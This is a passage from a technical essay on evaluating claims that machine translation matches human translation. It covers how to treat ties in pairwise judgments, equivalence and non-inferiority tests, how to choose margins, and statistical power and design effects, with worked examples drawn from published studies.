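The other traditional approach keeps every judgment and counts each tie as half a win for each side. The human's total becomes H + T/2 out of N = H + M + T. Läubli and colleagues take this rule from Emerson and Simon (1979), *Another Look at the Sign Test When Ties are Present*, and report that it wouldn't change any of their significance levels. Emerson and Simon warn that some treatments of ties produce odd results when used to calculate confidence intervals, the ranges of values that are plausible given the data.

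Splitting ties is also common outside translation. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes an earlier ranking method for Chatbot Arena that counts a tie as halfway between a win and a loss. Half-votes become a problem in an ordinary binomial test, which requires every judgment to be a whole vote for one side. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* accepts half-wins as a practical way to estimate competitors' strength but notes that they violate the binomial assumption.

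### Keeping all three outcomes

Net preference avoids this problem. If pH is the share of all judgments that favour the human and pM the share that favour the machine, the net preference is

d = pH − pM

*Revisiting Context Choices for Context-aware Machine Translation* reports this figure, multiplied by 100, as its main human result.

To find its variance, score each judgment 1 if it favours the human, −1 if it favours the machine and 0 if it is a tie. The average score is d. Squaring the scores turns each decisive judgment into 1 and leaves each tie at 0, so the average squared score is pH + pM. The variance of one judgment is the average square minus the square of the average, and dividing by the number of judgments gives the variance of the net preference:

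Var(d) = (pH + pM − d²) / N

The square root is the standard error. The formula treats judgments as independent, so it understates the standard error when the same few raters make all of them.

Suppose that in study A, 65 judgments favour the human, 35 favour the machine and none are ties. Study B has the same counts plus 900 ties.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Human win rate, ties dropped | 65% | 65% |
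| Sign test, ties dropped | p ≈ 0.0035 | p ≈ 0.0035 |
| Human share, ties split | 65% | 51.5% |
| Ordinary binomial test, ties split | p ≈ 0.0035 | p ≈ 0.36 |
| Net preference | 30 points | 3 points |
| Standard error of net preference | 9.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Net preference ÷ standard error (z) | 3.1 | 3.0 |

The two studies found different things, although their results look the same from the first two rows alone. In study A, the raters almost always saw a difference and usually preferred the human translation, while in study B, nine out of ten judgments were ties. If study B used a representative sample of a company's documents and its raters were careful, the company could switch to machine translation and expect people to prefer the human version only slightly more often than the machine's.

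The p-value of 0.36 errs in the other direction. The binomial test on 515 "votes" out of 1,000 assumes that every judgment could have moved the total by a whole vote. But 900 of them were fixed at half a vote, so the test overstates the standard error about threefold. A forced-choice study would give roughly the same p-value if all 900 undecided raters tossed a coin and the coins split evenly, so removing the tie option would have hidden a real preference.

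The correct variance brings the significance back, with z at about 3.0 (anything beyond about 2 is significant at the usual 5% level). It is no accident that this is so close to study A's value. If raters had no preference, d would be zero and the variance would be (pH + pM)/N. Dividing the observed net preference by the square root of that gives

z = (H − M) / √(H + M)

N and T have both dropped out, so z is exactly 30/10, or 3, for both studies. Ties therefore hardly affect whether a preference can be detected, but they greatly affect how large it is. Careful statistical work does not always discard ties even when testing only for a preference. Krauth (1973), in *An Asymptotic UMP Sign Test in the Presence of Ties*, proved that a version of the sign test that takes ties into account is the most powerful one available in large samples.

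Dropping ties is most misleading when a claim of parity is true. Suppose that of 1,000 judgments, 5 favour the human, 5 favour the machine and 990 are ties. Without the ties, the study has ten judgments and a win rate that could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%, so it looks too small to be informative. With the ties included, the net preference is zero, give or take less than a percentage point. Net preference therefore also suits an equivalence test, which has to show that a difference is small. A parity study that reports only a win rate and a p-value omits the number readers most need, which they could calculate if the study also published H, M and T.

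### Models that include ties

WMT and the chatbot leaderboards compare many systems at once, so they often fit a statistical model that gives each system a strength. The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the human's chance of winning is

P(human) = πH / (πH + πM)

where πH and πM are the strengths of the two candidates. If the human is twice as strong, it wins two times out of three. The model has no room for ties, and two extensions add them in different ways.

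Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, adds a threshold θ, which is 1 when there are no ties and grows as they become more common:

P(human) = πH / (πH + θπM)
P(machine) = πM / (πM + θπH)

Whatever probability is left over goes to a tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* interprets the threshold as a limit on what the judge can notice, so that a difference below it ends in a tie. Davidson's version, from 1970, instead adds a term for ties to the denominator:

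P(human) = πH / (πH + πM + ν√(πHπM))
P(tie) = ν√(πHπM) / (πH + πM + ν√(πHπM))

*Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) explains that the number ν describes how common ties are in general. Both Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's make ties more likely when the candidates are close in strength. In Davidson's model, the odds between human and machine among decisive judgments are always πH to πM, however many ties there are. In Rao and Kupper's, the threshold also affects those odds, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out.

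Fitting both models to the invented studies shows the difference. For study A, both estimate the human's strength at 1.86 times the machine's, which is 65/35. For study B, Davidson's model gives 1.86 again and fits the 900 ties with a ν of about 19. Rao and Kupper's model gives 1.38, because in that model ties are evidence that the translations are closer in strength than the decisive votes suggest.

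Each model fits study B perfectly, since each has two adjustable numbers and the data contain only two independent shares. The counts therefore can't be used to choose between the models, and the choice depends on what the raters meant by a tie. If they mostly called ties because they couldn't see a difference, Rao and Kupper's lower figure makes more sense. If they called ties out of boredom, the ties contain no information about quality and Davidson's figure is better. When a study compares many systems, researchers can check how well a model fits. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) did this for machine-learning programs and found, to its authors' surprise, that Davidson's model fitted worse than crude rules such as splitting ties or ignoring them.

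TrueSkill began as a rating system for players on Xbox Live, and Sakaguchi and colleagues adapted it for WMT. It describes each system's ability with a bell curve, whose centre is the current estimate and whose width is the uncertainty about it. A related model by Hopkins and May, which Sakaguchi and colleagues also tested, shows most simply how ties arise. Each judgment draws a quality for each of the two translations, adds some noise for the rater, and ends in a tie if the two results are within a distance ε of each other. The chance of a tie is

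P(tie) = Φ((ε − Δ)/s) − Φ((−ε − Δ)/s)

where Δ is the difference between the systems' average qualities, s is the spread of the difference between the two draws, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. At the settings in that test (ε = 0.5 and s ≈ 1.58), two systems of exactly equal average quality would tie only about 25% of the time. The rest of their comparisons would produce winners, through luck in the particular sentences and raters.

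TrueSkill updates its estimates after each judgment and changes them more when the result is surprising. If a strong system ties with a weak one, the two estimates move towards each other. If two systems with equal estimates tie, neither estimate moves, but the uncertainty about both shrinks. Ties therefore count as evidence that two systems are close, as they do in Rao and Kupper's model.

Sophisticated methods for ranking systems were barely more accurate than a simple one once there were plenty of data. After training on 6,400 comparisons by researchers, TrueSkill correctly predicted 49.7% of new judgments, and the simple method that leaves ties out predicted 49.5%. The highest achievable score was 52.5%, from always guessing each pair's most frequent outcome. TrueSkill's advantage was larger with 400 comparisons, at 48.4% against 46.0%.

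TrueSkill is less helpful to readers of a parity study. Toral and colleagues used it on 6,675 pairwise judgments of Microsoft's 2018 data and got 1.587 for the human translation, 1.231 for Microsoft's system and −2.819 for Google's. The human translation scored significantly higher than Microsoft's system, but readers can't tell from the 0.356 gap how often raters preferred the human translation or how often they saw no difference.

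### The fluency of whole documents in 2018

Läubli and colleagues published all three counts, so readers can apply every treatment of ties to their data. For the fluency of whole documents, 99 judgments favoured the human translation, 44 favoured the machine translation and 57 were ties.

| Treatment | Estimate | z |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | Human wins 69.2% of decisive judgments | 4.6 |
| Split ties, ordinary binomial test | Human gets 63.8% of all judgments | 3.9 |
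| Net preference | 27.5 points for the human | 4.9 |
| Davidson | Human 2.25 times as strong | – |
| Rao and Kupper | Human 1.86 times as strong | – |

Every way of counting ties favours the human translation, and all three tests are significant at the 0.001 level, which agrees with the published result. The size of the preference is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the net preference runs from about 16 to 39 points, and it would be wider if it allowed for there being only four raters. Raters preferred the human translation 49.5% of the time, not 69% as the first row might suggest.

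Ties made up 17% of fluency judgments on sentences and 28.5% on documents. Most of this increase arises because the researchers discarded the document judgments of one rater, who had called only 4 ties in 104 sentences. The only rater whose answers count in both conditions called ties on 31% of sentences and 16% of documents. The overall increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that good and bad sentences offset each other over a whole article.

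The four raters who judged documents called between 8 and 18 ties in 50, but all of them favoured the human translation, by net preferences of 22 to 32 percentage points. That consistency is reassuring, because the ties could hide a preference for the machine. If the raters had been forced to choose and had picked the machine in all 57 ties, it would have won by 101 to 99. The individual totals show no sign of such a preference. The rater who called the most ties chose the human translation in 24 of the other 32 documents, the highest rate of the four.

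## The difference between no significant difference and equivalence

The adequacy judgments that Läubli and colleagues collected on single sentences show parity by the definition that Hassan and colleagues used, because raters preferred the machine translation 103 times and the human translation 86 times, and the difference was not significant. But the same counts are compatible with a strong preference for the machine and with a slight one for the human. Showing that two sets of translations are about equally good requires a different kind of test.

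### From "p > 0.05" to "parity"

The reasoning behind a claim of this kind runs as follows:

1. If raters had no preference overall, results like these would not be surprising (p > 0.05).
2. So the study gives no good reason to reject the idea that raters have no preference.
3. So raters have no preference, or none large enough to matter.
4. So the machine's translations are as good as the human's.

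A significance test supports only the first two statements. It doesn't support the third, because data that fit "no preference" may fit a sizeable preference just as well. Similarly, someone who skims one page of a 300-page book and sees no typos hasn't shown that the book has none. The fourth statement also assumes that raters judged everything that matters about a translation, but Microsoft's raters judged only meaning.

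This mistake is also common outside translation. In *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, Lakens (2017) counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect". Almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

The second statement would support the third if the study would almost certainly have detected any preference that mattered. Microsoft's definition doesn't require this, so a weak study is more likely to find parity than a strong one. Suppose translators prefer the human version in 50% of judgments and the machine's in 40%, and call a tie in the other 10%. This is a real net preference of 10 points for the human version. A study with 2,000 independent judgments would almost always detect it. With 200 judgments, a study would miss it and report parity about 70% of the time, and with 50, about 90% of the time. If careless raters answered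 at random for half of the 200 judgments, that study's chance of reporting parity would also rise to about 90%.

In the second round of Microsoft's scoring, the translation made by correcting Google's output scored 0.079 standard deviations below the human translation made from scratch. The difference was not significant, so the two shared a ranking cluster. When the team pooled all three rounds on the same sentences, the gap was still 0.079, but with three times as many scores it was significant. By the team's definition, the corrected translation was at parity in the second round but not in the pooled data.

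Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, deliberately produced the same effect with a small sample. Crowd workers rescored Combo-6, Microsoft's best system, against the from-scratch human translation. On about 900 segments, shown in order within their documents, the human translation led by a statistically significant 3.8 points out of 100. On about 110 whole documents, it led by 2.9 points, which was not significant, although after adjustment for each rater's strictness its lead was larger than on the segments. Graham and colleagues had expected no significant difference on the documents because the sample was so small, and they warn against reading that result as parity.

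### In defence of the 2018 claim

Hassan and colleagues state their definition of parity near the start of their paper. Läubli and colleagues note that the word "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence of equivalence, but they still consider the finding noteworthy because the evaluation was strong.

The definition also followed the field's practice at WMT, which had long treated systems in the same ranking cluster as tied. When all the candidates are machines, a mistaken tie does little harm beyond ranking one system too high. Läubli and colleagues argue that a tie between a machine and a professional translator has more serious implications and so deserves closer scrutiny.

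Microsoft's team also took more precautions than most. They entered several versions of their system in case one scored well by chance, and they ran the evaluation six times on four samples of sentences. They released the translations and every score, so other researchers could check the claim within months.

Six findings of no significant difference don't establish equivalence, and they can conceal a consistent gap. The human translation beat Combo-6 on all three additional samples by an average of about 0.07 standard deviations, nearly as large as the 0.079 gap that counted as significant for the corrected Google output. The team chose not to pool different samples because that might distort the adjusted scores. The machine was slightly ahead on the original sample, so the six rounds together don't show that the human translation was better, but they are only weak evidence that the two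 were equal.

### Reversing the burden of proof

In an equivalence test, researchers start by assuming that the difference is at least as large as some margin, then check whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. A small or sloppy study will usually fail to show equivalence, so researchers who want to claim it have a reason to collect more and better judgments.

The method comes from drug research, where a company may need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The usual version is the "two one-sided tests" procedure, or TOST, which Schuirmann described in 1987. Let D be the true net preference for the human translation and m the equivalence margin, the largest preference that would still be too small to matter. The two hypotheses are

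H₀: D ≤ −m or D ≥ m
H₁: −m < D < m

One test tries to rule out a preference for the machine of m or more, and the other tries to rule out a preference for the human of m or more. If d is the net preference in the study and SE is its standard error, the study shows equivalence at the 5% level when both of these hold:

(d + m) / SE > 1.645
(d − m) / SE < −1.645

In a standard bell curve, 5% of the area lies above 1.645. Suppose the margin is 10 points, the observed net preference is 2 and the standard error is 4. The two results are (2 + 10)/4 = 3 and (2 − 10)/4 = −2. The first is above 1.645 and the second is below −1.645, so the study shows equivalence.

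Both conditions are met, and the study shows equivalence, if the whole 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, lies between −m and m. In the example, the interval runs from −4.6 to 8.6, which is inside ±10. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on its own side. Running two tests doesn't raise the overall chance of wrongly declaring equivalence above 5%, since the true preference cannot be both below −m and above m.

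Often the difference matters in only one direction. A publisher thinking of replacing its translators with a machine needs to know that the machine isn't much worse, but won't mind if it's much better. The claim that the machine isn't much worse is called non-inferiority, and it requires only that the upper end of the interval be below m. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) describes an equivalence test as a non-inferiority test combined with a non-superiority test. Despite the name, a "non-inferior" machine may be slightly worse than the human, as long as the shortfall is within the margin.

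### Four possible results

A researcher can run both an ordinary significance test and an equivalence test on the same data. As *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* points out, both can reject their null hypotheses, or neither can. This gives four possible results, shown here with invented intervals and a margin of 10 points:

| Result | 90% interval for net preference | Verdict under Microsoft's definition |
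|---|---|---|
| Different, equivalence not shown | +12 to +24 | No parity |
| Equivalent, no significant difference | −5 to +3 | Parity |
| Different and equivalent | +2 to +6 | No parity |
| Undecided | −6 to +14 | Parity |

Under Microsoft's definition, a study that shows equivalence and a study that shows hardly anything both count as finding parity. The definition can also be too strict. In the third row, raters do prefer the human translation, but by so little that most customers wouldn't care. A machine is unlikely to match a human translator exactly, so a large enough study would nearly always find a significant difference, however trivial, and the machine would not qualify for parity.

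### The 2018 adequacy judgments as intervals

For single sentences, the net preference is (86 − 103) / 208, or −8.2 points, which favours the machine. The shares preferring the human and the machine add up to 0.909, so the variance formula for net preference gives a standard error of √((0.909 − 0.082²) / 208), or 6.6 points. The 90% interval extends 1.645 × 6.6, about 10.8 points, in each direction. Doing the same for documents gives:

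| Adequacy judgments | Net preference for the human | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | −8 points | −19 to +3 |
| Whole documents | +15 points | +4 to +26 |

These intervals treat every judgment as independent, so they are too narrow.

The sentence-level result shows non-inferiority at a margin of 5 points, because the upper end of the interval is below 5, but not equivalence at a margin of 10 points, because the interval extends to −19. So the study that found "no significant difference" gave some evidence that the machine's sentences weren't much worse, but it couldn't establish that the translations were equally adequate.

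On documents, the human translation was significantly better, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The preference could be 4 points, which might not matter to a buyer, or 26 points, which surely would. The results don't come close to establishing non-inferiority with a margin of 10 points, but they also don't show that the machine was worse by more than 10 points. The fluency judgments on documents do show this, because their 95% interval starts at about 16 points.

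Nobody chose a 5-point or 10-point margin before the study. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which reports equivalence tests on AI models used as judges, treats margins calculated from the data as "exclusion bounds". Such a bound shows which differences the data rule out, but doesn't establish equivalence. Read this way, the sentence judgments rule out a net preference of more than about 3 points for the human translation and of more than about 19 points for the machine translation.

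Even these bounds depend on which raters are included. Läubli and colleagues excluded two adequacy raters. If their sentence judgments are restored, there are 184 judgments for the human, 179 for the machine and 53 ties. The net preference becomes +1 point, with a 90% interval of −6 to +9. That would show equivalence at 10 points but not non-inferiority at 5, reversing both answers, so the conclusions are fragile even though the exclusion was reasonable.

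Concluding that showing more text changed people's preferences requires a test of the difference between the sentence and document results. It is not enough that p = 0.244 for sentences and p < 0.05 for documents. The net preferences differ by 23 points with a standard error of about 9, which is significant if all the judgments are independent. With the discarded raters included, the difference is 14 points with a standard error of 8, which is not significant.

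Microsoft's team could have reported from its own study that its machine was within 2 points of the human translation on the sample tested, which is more informative than "no significant difference". The study's adjusted scores have a standard deviation of about 1, so with 1,827 scores for each candidate, the standard error of the difference between two candidates is about √(2/1827), or 0.033. One standard deviation corresponds to roughly 21 points on the raters' scale. The 90% interval therefore runs from about 1.5 points in the machine's favour to less than 1 point in the human's. But raters scored the same sentences repeatedly, so this interval is a poor guide to other news. The human translation led by 1.4 and 2.1 points on other samples, which suggests that the interval is too narrow.

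### Translation studies that set a margin

Tests of this kind are rare in translation research. No published study appears to have tested two-sided equivalence between human and machine translations of written text, and the parity claims of 2018 and 2019 relied on significance tests. Medical researchers, however, have run non-inferiority tests on translations because they are used to such tests from drug trials.

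*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) studied the written instructions that a Seattle children's hospital gives families when a patient goes home. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated 34 sets of instructions into Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. Other professional translators scored the translations from 1 to 5, in 148 sections, without knowing which were the machine's. The researchers and the hospital's language staff agreed that a difference of 0.2 points would matter clinically, and used this as the margin.

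The Spanish results were the closest:

| Quality | Human minus machine | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Machine non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.38 | 0.23 to 0.53 | Yes | No |
| Adequacy | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.19 | No | Yes |
| Meaning | 0.08 | −0.04 to 0.20 | No | No |
| Severity of errors | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.14 | No | Yes |

Under Microsoft's definition, the machine would be at parity on meaning. But the interval reaches 0.20, so the study hasn't ruled out a difference that the hospital's staff consider important. Adequacy has the same estimated difference and passes only because its interval stops at 0.19. The two results are nearly identical but get opposite labels, which is a good reason to read the intervals as well as the verdicts.

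The result for meaning also depends on how strict the test is. Martos and colleagues used a 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side. A 90% interval would end at about 0.18, so the machine translation would have passed.

Martos and colleagues treat any interval that reaches the margin as evidence of inferiority, and so describe the Spanish machine translations as inferior in meaning. This is the opposite of the mistake behind many parity claims, which treat a failure to find a difference as evidence of equality. Failing to show that the machine is good enough doesn't show that it is worse, so the Spanish result for meaning is inconclusive. The verdict of inferiority is justified for Spanish fluency and for all four qualities in the other three languages, where the whole interval is above 0.2.

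The paper also makes the original mistake of treating a non-significant result as no difference. In Spanish, 8 of the 34 machine-translated sets of instructions and 4 of the 34 professional ones contained an error that could affect a patient's care. The difference was not significant (p = 0.22), and the paper says that "there was no difference". But twice as many of the machine-translated sets were flawed, and a sample of 34 is too small to tell whether that was due to chance.

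*Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested an app that interprets speech between doctors and patients, so its results don't carry over to written translation. The study compared the app's recordings with those of certified medical interpreters in English and Spanish, using a 5-point scale and a non-inferiority margin of 0.30 set in advance. For completeness, interpreters scored 4.87 and the app 4.73. The app was significantly worse but still non-inferior, because the upper end of the difference's 95% interval was 0.25, within the margin. For vocabulary, the paired test found no significant difference (p = 0.06), though a second analysis did find one. The interval reached 0.32, beyond the margin, so the app was not shown to be non-inferior. Under Microsoft's definition, the paired tests would have led to the opposite conclusions, parity on vocabulary but not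 on completeness.

Research on how to evaluate machine translation also found a real but trivial difference. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) had professional translators give ESA scores to English-to-Korean translations. Some documents were patchworks, in which each segment could come from a different system. Segments scored 1.09 points higher in a patchwork than when shown alone, with a 90% interval of 0.52 to 1.65. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is significant, but the whole interval is well inside the 3-point margin the researchers had set in advance.

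Scores for patchworks and ordinary documents were also equivalent at that margin. But when other raters saw matched passages and were asked which one read like the work of a single translator, they picked the ordinary document 87.3% of the time. The ESA scores didn't reflect this difference in coherence. An equivalence test can only show that two things are close on what the study measured, so a parity study that used ESA scores could also miss a machine's inconsistent style or terminology.

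### Where a margin could come from

The equivalence margin could be based on how much professional translators differ from each other. If a machine's translation is as close to one professional's as a second professional's is, it seems unfair to call the machine worse than human. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) takes this approach to whether AI models can replace people who label data. It bases its margin on how much agreement varies among groups of human annotators, since researchers already tolerate that much variation.

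In translation this could easily produce a margin that is too wide. When Läubli and colleagues compared two professional translations in 2020, raters preferred one by a net 24 points. With a margin of 24 points, the machine in the 2018 document comparison would only narrowly fail a non-inferiority test, although raters clearly preferred the human translation. A large gap between two translators may just mean that one of them did a poor job, and the buyer presumably wants a machine that can replace the good one. It would be safer to use only a fraction of the gap, or to measure it between translators whose work has passed a quality check.

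A margin could instead reflect what users notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* (Harms and Lakens, 2018) gives an example from back pain research, in which patients mark their pain on a 100-millimetre line. Patients say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal" when the change reaches about 9 millimetres, so researchers can treat smaller changes as unimportant. A translation researcher could similarly give people pairs of manuals with known score differences and find how large the difference must be before they call one manual slightly better. This would work well for style but badly for accuracy, because people who read only the translation won't notice that "three tablets" has become "two".

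A buyer who knows how much errors cost can calculate a margin. Suppose a company pays $60 for a human translation of a help page, machine translation costs almost nothing, and each page that confuses customers leads to $500 of extra support calls. Machine translation then saves about $6,000 per hundred pages, enough to cover the calls from 12 additional confusing pages. The company could therefore set the margin at 12 percentage points, or lower if it also cares about annoying its customers. For dosage instructions, the same calculation would give a margin near zero, since one error could injure someone.

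When there is no theoretical or practical threshold, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has enough resources to detect. With 100 people in each of two groups, this gives a margin of about 0.41 standard deviations. That is larger than the 0.33 that separated Combo-6 from the Sogou system in Microsoft's table, and nobody would have called those two equally good. This approach also shares part of the problem with Microsoft's definition, because a smaller study gets a wider margin. It is still an improvement because readers can see the margin and reject it.

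A margin that suits one comparison may not suit another. Three points was reasonable for Kim and colleagues, who were testing whether the way they assembled and showed the text affected scores. But in the same data, the human translation scored 91.8 on ordinary documents and GPT-4.1 scored 89.2, and a significance test placed GPT-4.1 in a lower cluster. That 2.6-point gap is within the 3-point margin, so a parity study using the same margin could find the two equivalent if it had enough data.

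Margins can also accumulate. If a company accepts each new version of a system because it is at most 5 points worse than the previous one, the fourth replacement could be 20 points worse than the original. Comparing every version with the same human translation prevents this.

### Is every margin arbitrary?

Critics can fairly object that researchers can get the conclusion they want by choosing the margin. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) tested whether methods for scoring summaries still worked after machine translation. The paper had no strong basis for choosing a margin, and found that the number of equivalent results depended heavily on which one it used. When Singh and colleagues tightened their margin from 0.30 to 0.20 and repeated the analysis on two of their three scenarios, only terminology was still non-inferior.

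But a study that doesn't state a margin still has an arbitrary one, set in effect by how many judgments its budget allows. With 208 judgments, including 19 ties, a sign test finds a significant preference only when the two sides are at least 13 points apart. Under Microsoft's definition, any smaller observed gap counts as parity. With a similar share of ties, the cut-off would be about 26 points for 50 judgments and about 4 for 2,000. Nobody has to defend this threshold. A stated margin is also a judgment call, but readers can argue about whether 10 points is too much.

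Researchers can register the margin before collecting any scores, so that they can't widen it afterwards to fit the result. They can also publish the interval along with the margin, as *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends. A reader who thinks 10 points is too lenient can then apply a margin of 5 to the same interval. The interval also shows whether any remaining difference favours human or machine translation, which the word "equivalent" doesn't indicate.

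### Bayesian alternatives

Bayesian methods address the more natural question of how likely it is, given the data, that the difference is small. Researchers start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believed before the study, and update it with the results. Harms and Lakens describe two ways to apply this to null results.

The first is to calculate the probability that the true difference falls within a "region of practical equivalence", which has the same role as an equivalence margin. Suppose that, before the 2018 study, every combination of human wins, machine wins and ties was equally likely. After the adequacy judgments on sentences, the probability that the true net preference is within 10 points of zero is about 61%. The probability that raters prefer the machine by more than 10 points is 38%, and the probability that they prefer the human by that much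 is less than 1%. For documents, the probability of being within 10 points of zero is about 23%. These figures again treat judgments as independent. They show the uncertainty better than "not significant" does, but they still depend on the choice of 10 points.

The second is the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. It can support a claim of exactly no preference, which an equivalence test can't do, but the result depends on the alternative hypothesis chosen. Leaving out ties, the human won 86 of 189 sentence judgments. If the alternative is that every win rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely, the data favour "no preference" by about 5 to 1. But that alternative predicts the data poorly because it includes win rates near 0% and 100%, which were never plausible for two translations this close in quality. If the alternative allows only win rates between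 40% and 60%, the ratio falls to about 1.1 to 1, which barely favours either hypothesis.

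## How many texts and judgments a study needs

A study that is too small will usually report a tie between human and machine translation, even if one is better. A study with many judgments can still be too small, because those judgments may all concern the same few texts.

### Power

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%, which means missing one in five such differences. Before Graham and colleagues had Microsoft's translations rescored, they calculated the power of the rank-sum test, which WMT used to form its ranking clusters. They measured the size of a difference by how often the better candidate gets the lower score, which is 50% when the candidates are equal.

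| Texts per candidate | Better side scores lower 40% of the time | 44% | 47% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 110 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 385 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 880 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 1,485 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

WMT typically used about 1,500 segments, enough to detect a difference between 47% and 50%. Detecting that difference takes about four times as many texts as detecting one between 44% and 50%, because it is half as large.

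The same rule applies to scores out of 100. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022) reports that crowd workers' scores at WMT 2021 had a standard deviation of about 29 points. With that much spread, and each score on a different text, a study needs about 1,500 scores per candidate to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. It needs about 13,600 to detect a 1-point difference, and about 54,000 to detect the half-point by which Microsoft's Combo-6 led the human translation in 2018.

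Differences this small are common among good systems. The top five Chinese-to-English systems at WMT 2019 were within 3 points of each other, according to *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021). Wei and colleagues analyzed 4,004 comparisons of translation systems that Microsoft had run over two years, each with about 600 judgments per system. For Chinese to English, the comparisons could reliably detect differences of 2.6 points or more, but the median difference was 1.5, so most of the differences were too small to detect reliably.

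### Nine ratings of the same sentence

Hassan and colleagues reported at least 1,827 scores for each candidate, which sounds like plenty. Graham and colleagues went through the released data and separated the number of distinct texts, n, from the number of judgments, N. Without the quality-control items, Combo-6 had 1,629 judgments on only 181 texts, because three raters had scored each text in each of three rounds. Only 92 of the 181 were originally written in Chinese. (Microsoft's three further samples covered other sentences, but the team analysed each sample separately.)

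On those 92 texts, the human translation scored 67.1, Combo-6 scored 64.3 and WMT's original reference scored 61.1. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020), in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, show all three in the same ranking cluster. With so few texts, the test could not distinguish even the highest and lowest scores, which were six points apart.

Repeated ratings add less information than they seem to. If a sentence contains a pun that the machine misses, all nine raters may mark it down, but the study has still only learned about one pun. Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect. If each text gets m judgments, and ρ is the correlation between judgments of the same text, then

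design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing N by the design effect gives the number of independent judgments that would be equally precise. Suppose nine people rate each of 100 texts and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.3, or 3.4, so the 900 judgments are about as precise as 265 texts rated once each. Adding raters for the same 100 texts would never raise the equivalent number of independent judgments above 100/0.3, or about 333.

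Graham and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers and using n as the sample size. Treating 900 judgments as 100 would be a little too strict, since repeated ratings cancel out some of the raters' noise. A good compromise is to average the judgments of each text and run the test on the averages. The sample size is then n, but each average is more reliable than a single rating.

### Fifty documents or a hundred?

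The 2018 study by Läubli and colleagues has the same problem, and its two published accounts differ on how bad it is. The later account describes two non-overlapping sets of documents with two raters on each, which would make 100 distinct documents for each question. But the appendix to the original paper compares every pair of raters on the same 50 documents. The study's public data repository, *Has Neural Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018), lists only 55 articles, and the two sets there contain the same articles, with different ones turned into traps. So each question rests on 50 documents, each judged four times.

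The appendix gives enough detail to calculate how much this matters:

| Judgments of whole documents | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 200 | 200 |
| Correlation within a document (ρ) | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Design effect | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Equivalent independent judgments | about 130 | about 90 |
| Net preference for the human | 15 points | 27.5 points |
| 95% interval, treating judgments as independent | +2 to +28 | +16 to +39 |
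| 95% interval, treating documents as independent | −1 to +31 | +11 to +44 |
| p-value, treating documents as independent | 0.07 | 0.002 |

Raters still clearly prefer the human translation on fluency, but their preference on adequacy is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. The adequacy result is therefore weaker evidence against parity than the published p-value suggests, though it doesn't establish parity.

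### Raters are a sample too

The corrected intervals account for how the result might differ with other documents, but not with other raters. Someone who reads that a machine has reached human parity on news will expect this to hold for next week's news and for readers who weren't in the study.

The four adequacy raters had net preferences for the human translation of −4, +14, +20 and +30 points on whole documents. If we treat these raters as a sample of professional translators, the 95% interval for the average preference runs from −8 to +38. The fluency raters were much closer together, and the same calculation gives +19 to +36. A different panel would very probably also have preferred the human translation on fluency, but it's hard to say whether it would have done so on adequacy.

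A mixed-effects model handles texts and raters together. For side-by-side comparisons, it describes rater j's preference on text i as

dᵢⱼ = μ + tᵢ + rⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average preference for the human translation, which is what the study is trying to estimate. The term tᵢ is how much more the human is preferred on this text than on most, rⱼ is how much more this rater prefers the human than most raters do, and eᵢⱼ is everything else. The model treats the texts and raters as random draws from larger populations. If n texts get equal numbers of judgments, and R raters each make an equal share of the N judgments, the variance of the estimate is

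σ²(text)/n + σ²(rater)/R + σ²(other)/N

Collecting more judgments from the same people on the same texts shrinks only the last term. To see what this means for a budget, suppose the three standard deviations are 40, 10 and 80 points of net preference. Each of these designs uses 400 judgments:

| Texts | Raters | Judgments per text | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 7.5 points |
| 100 | 8 | 4 | 6.7 points |
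| 400 | 4 | 1 | 6.7 points |
| 400 | 8 | 1 | 5.7 points |

The last design is about as precise as the first would be with 175 texts, 7 raters and 700 judgments. Its weakness is that no two raters see the same text, so their agreement can't be measured. It therefore makes sense to have two people judge some of the texts. A mixed-effects model can't make up for having very few raters, because four people are too few to show how much raters in general vary.

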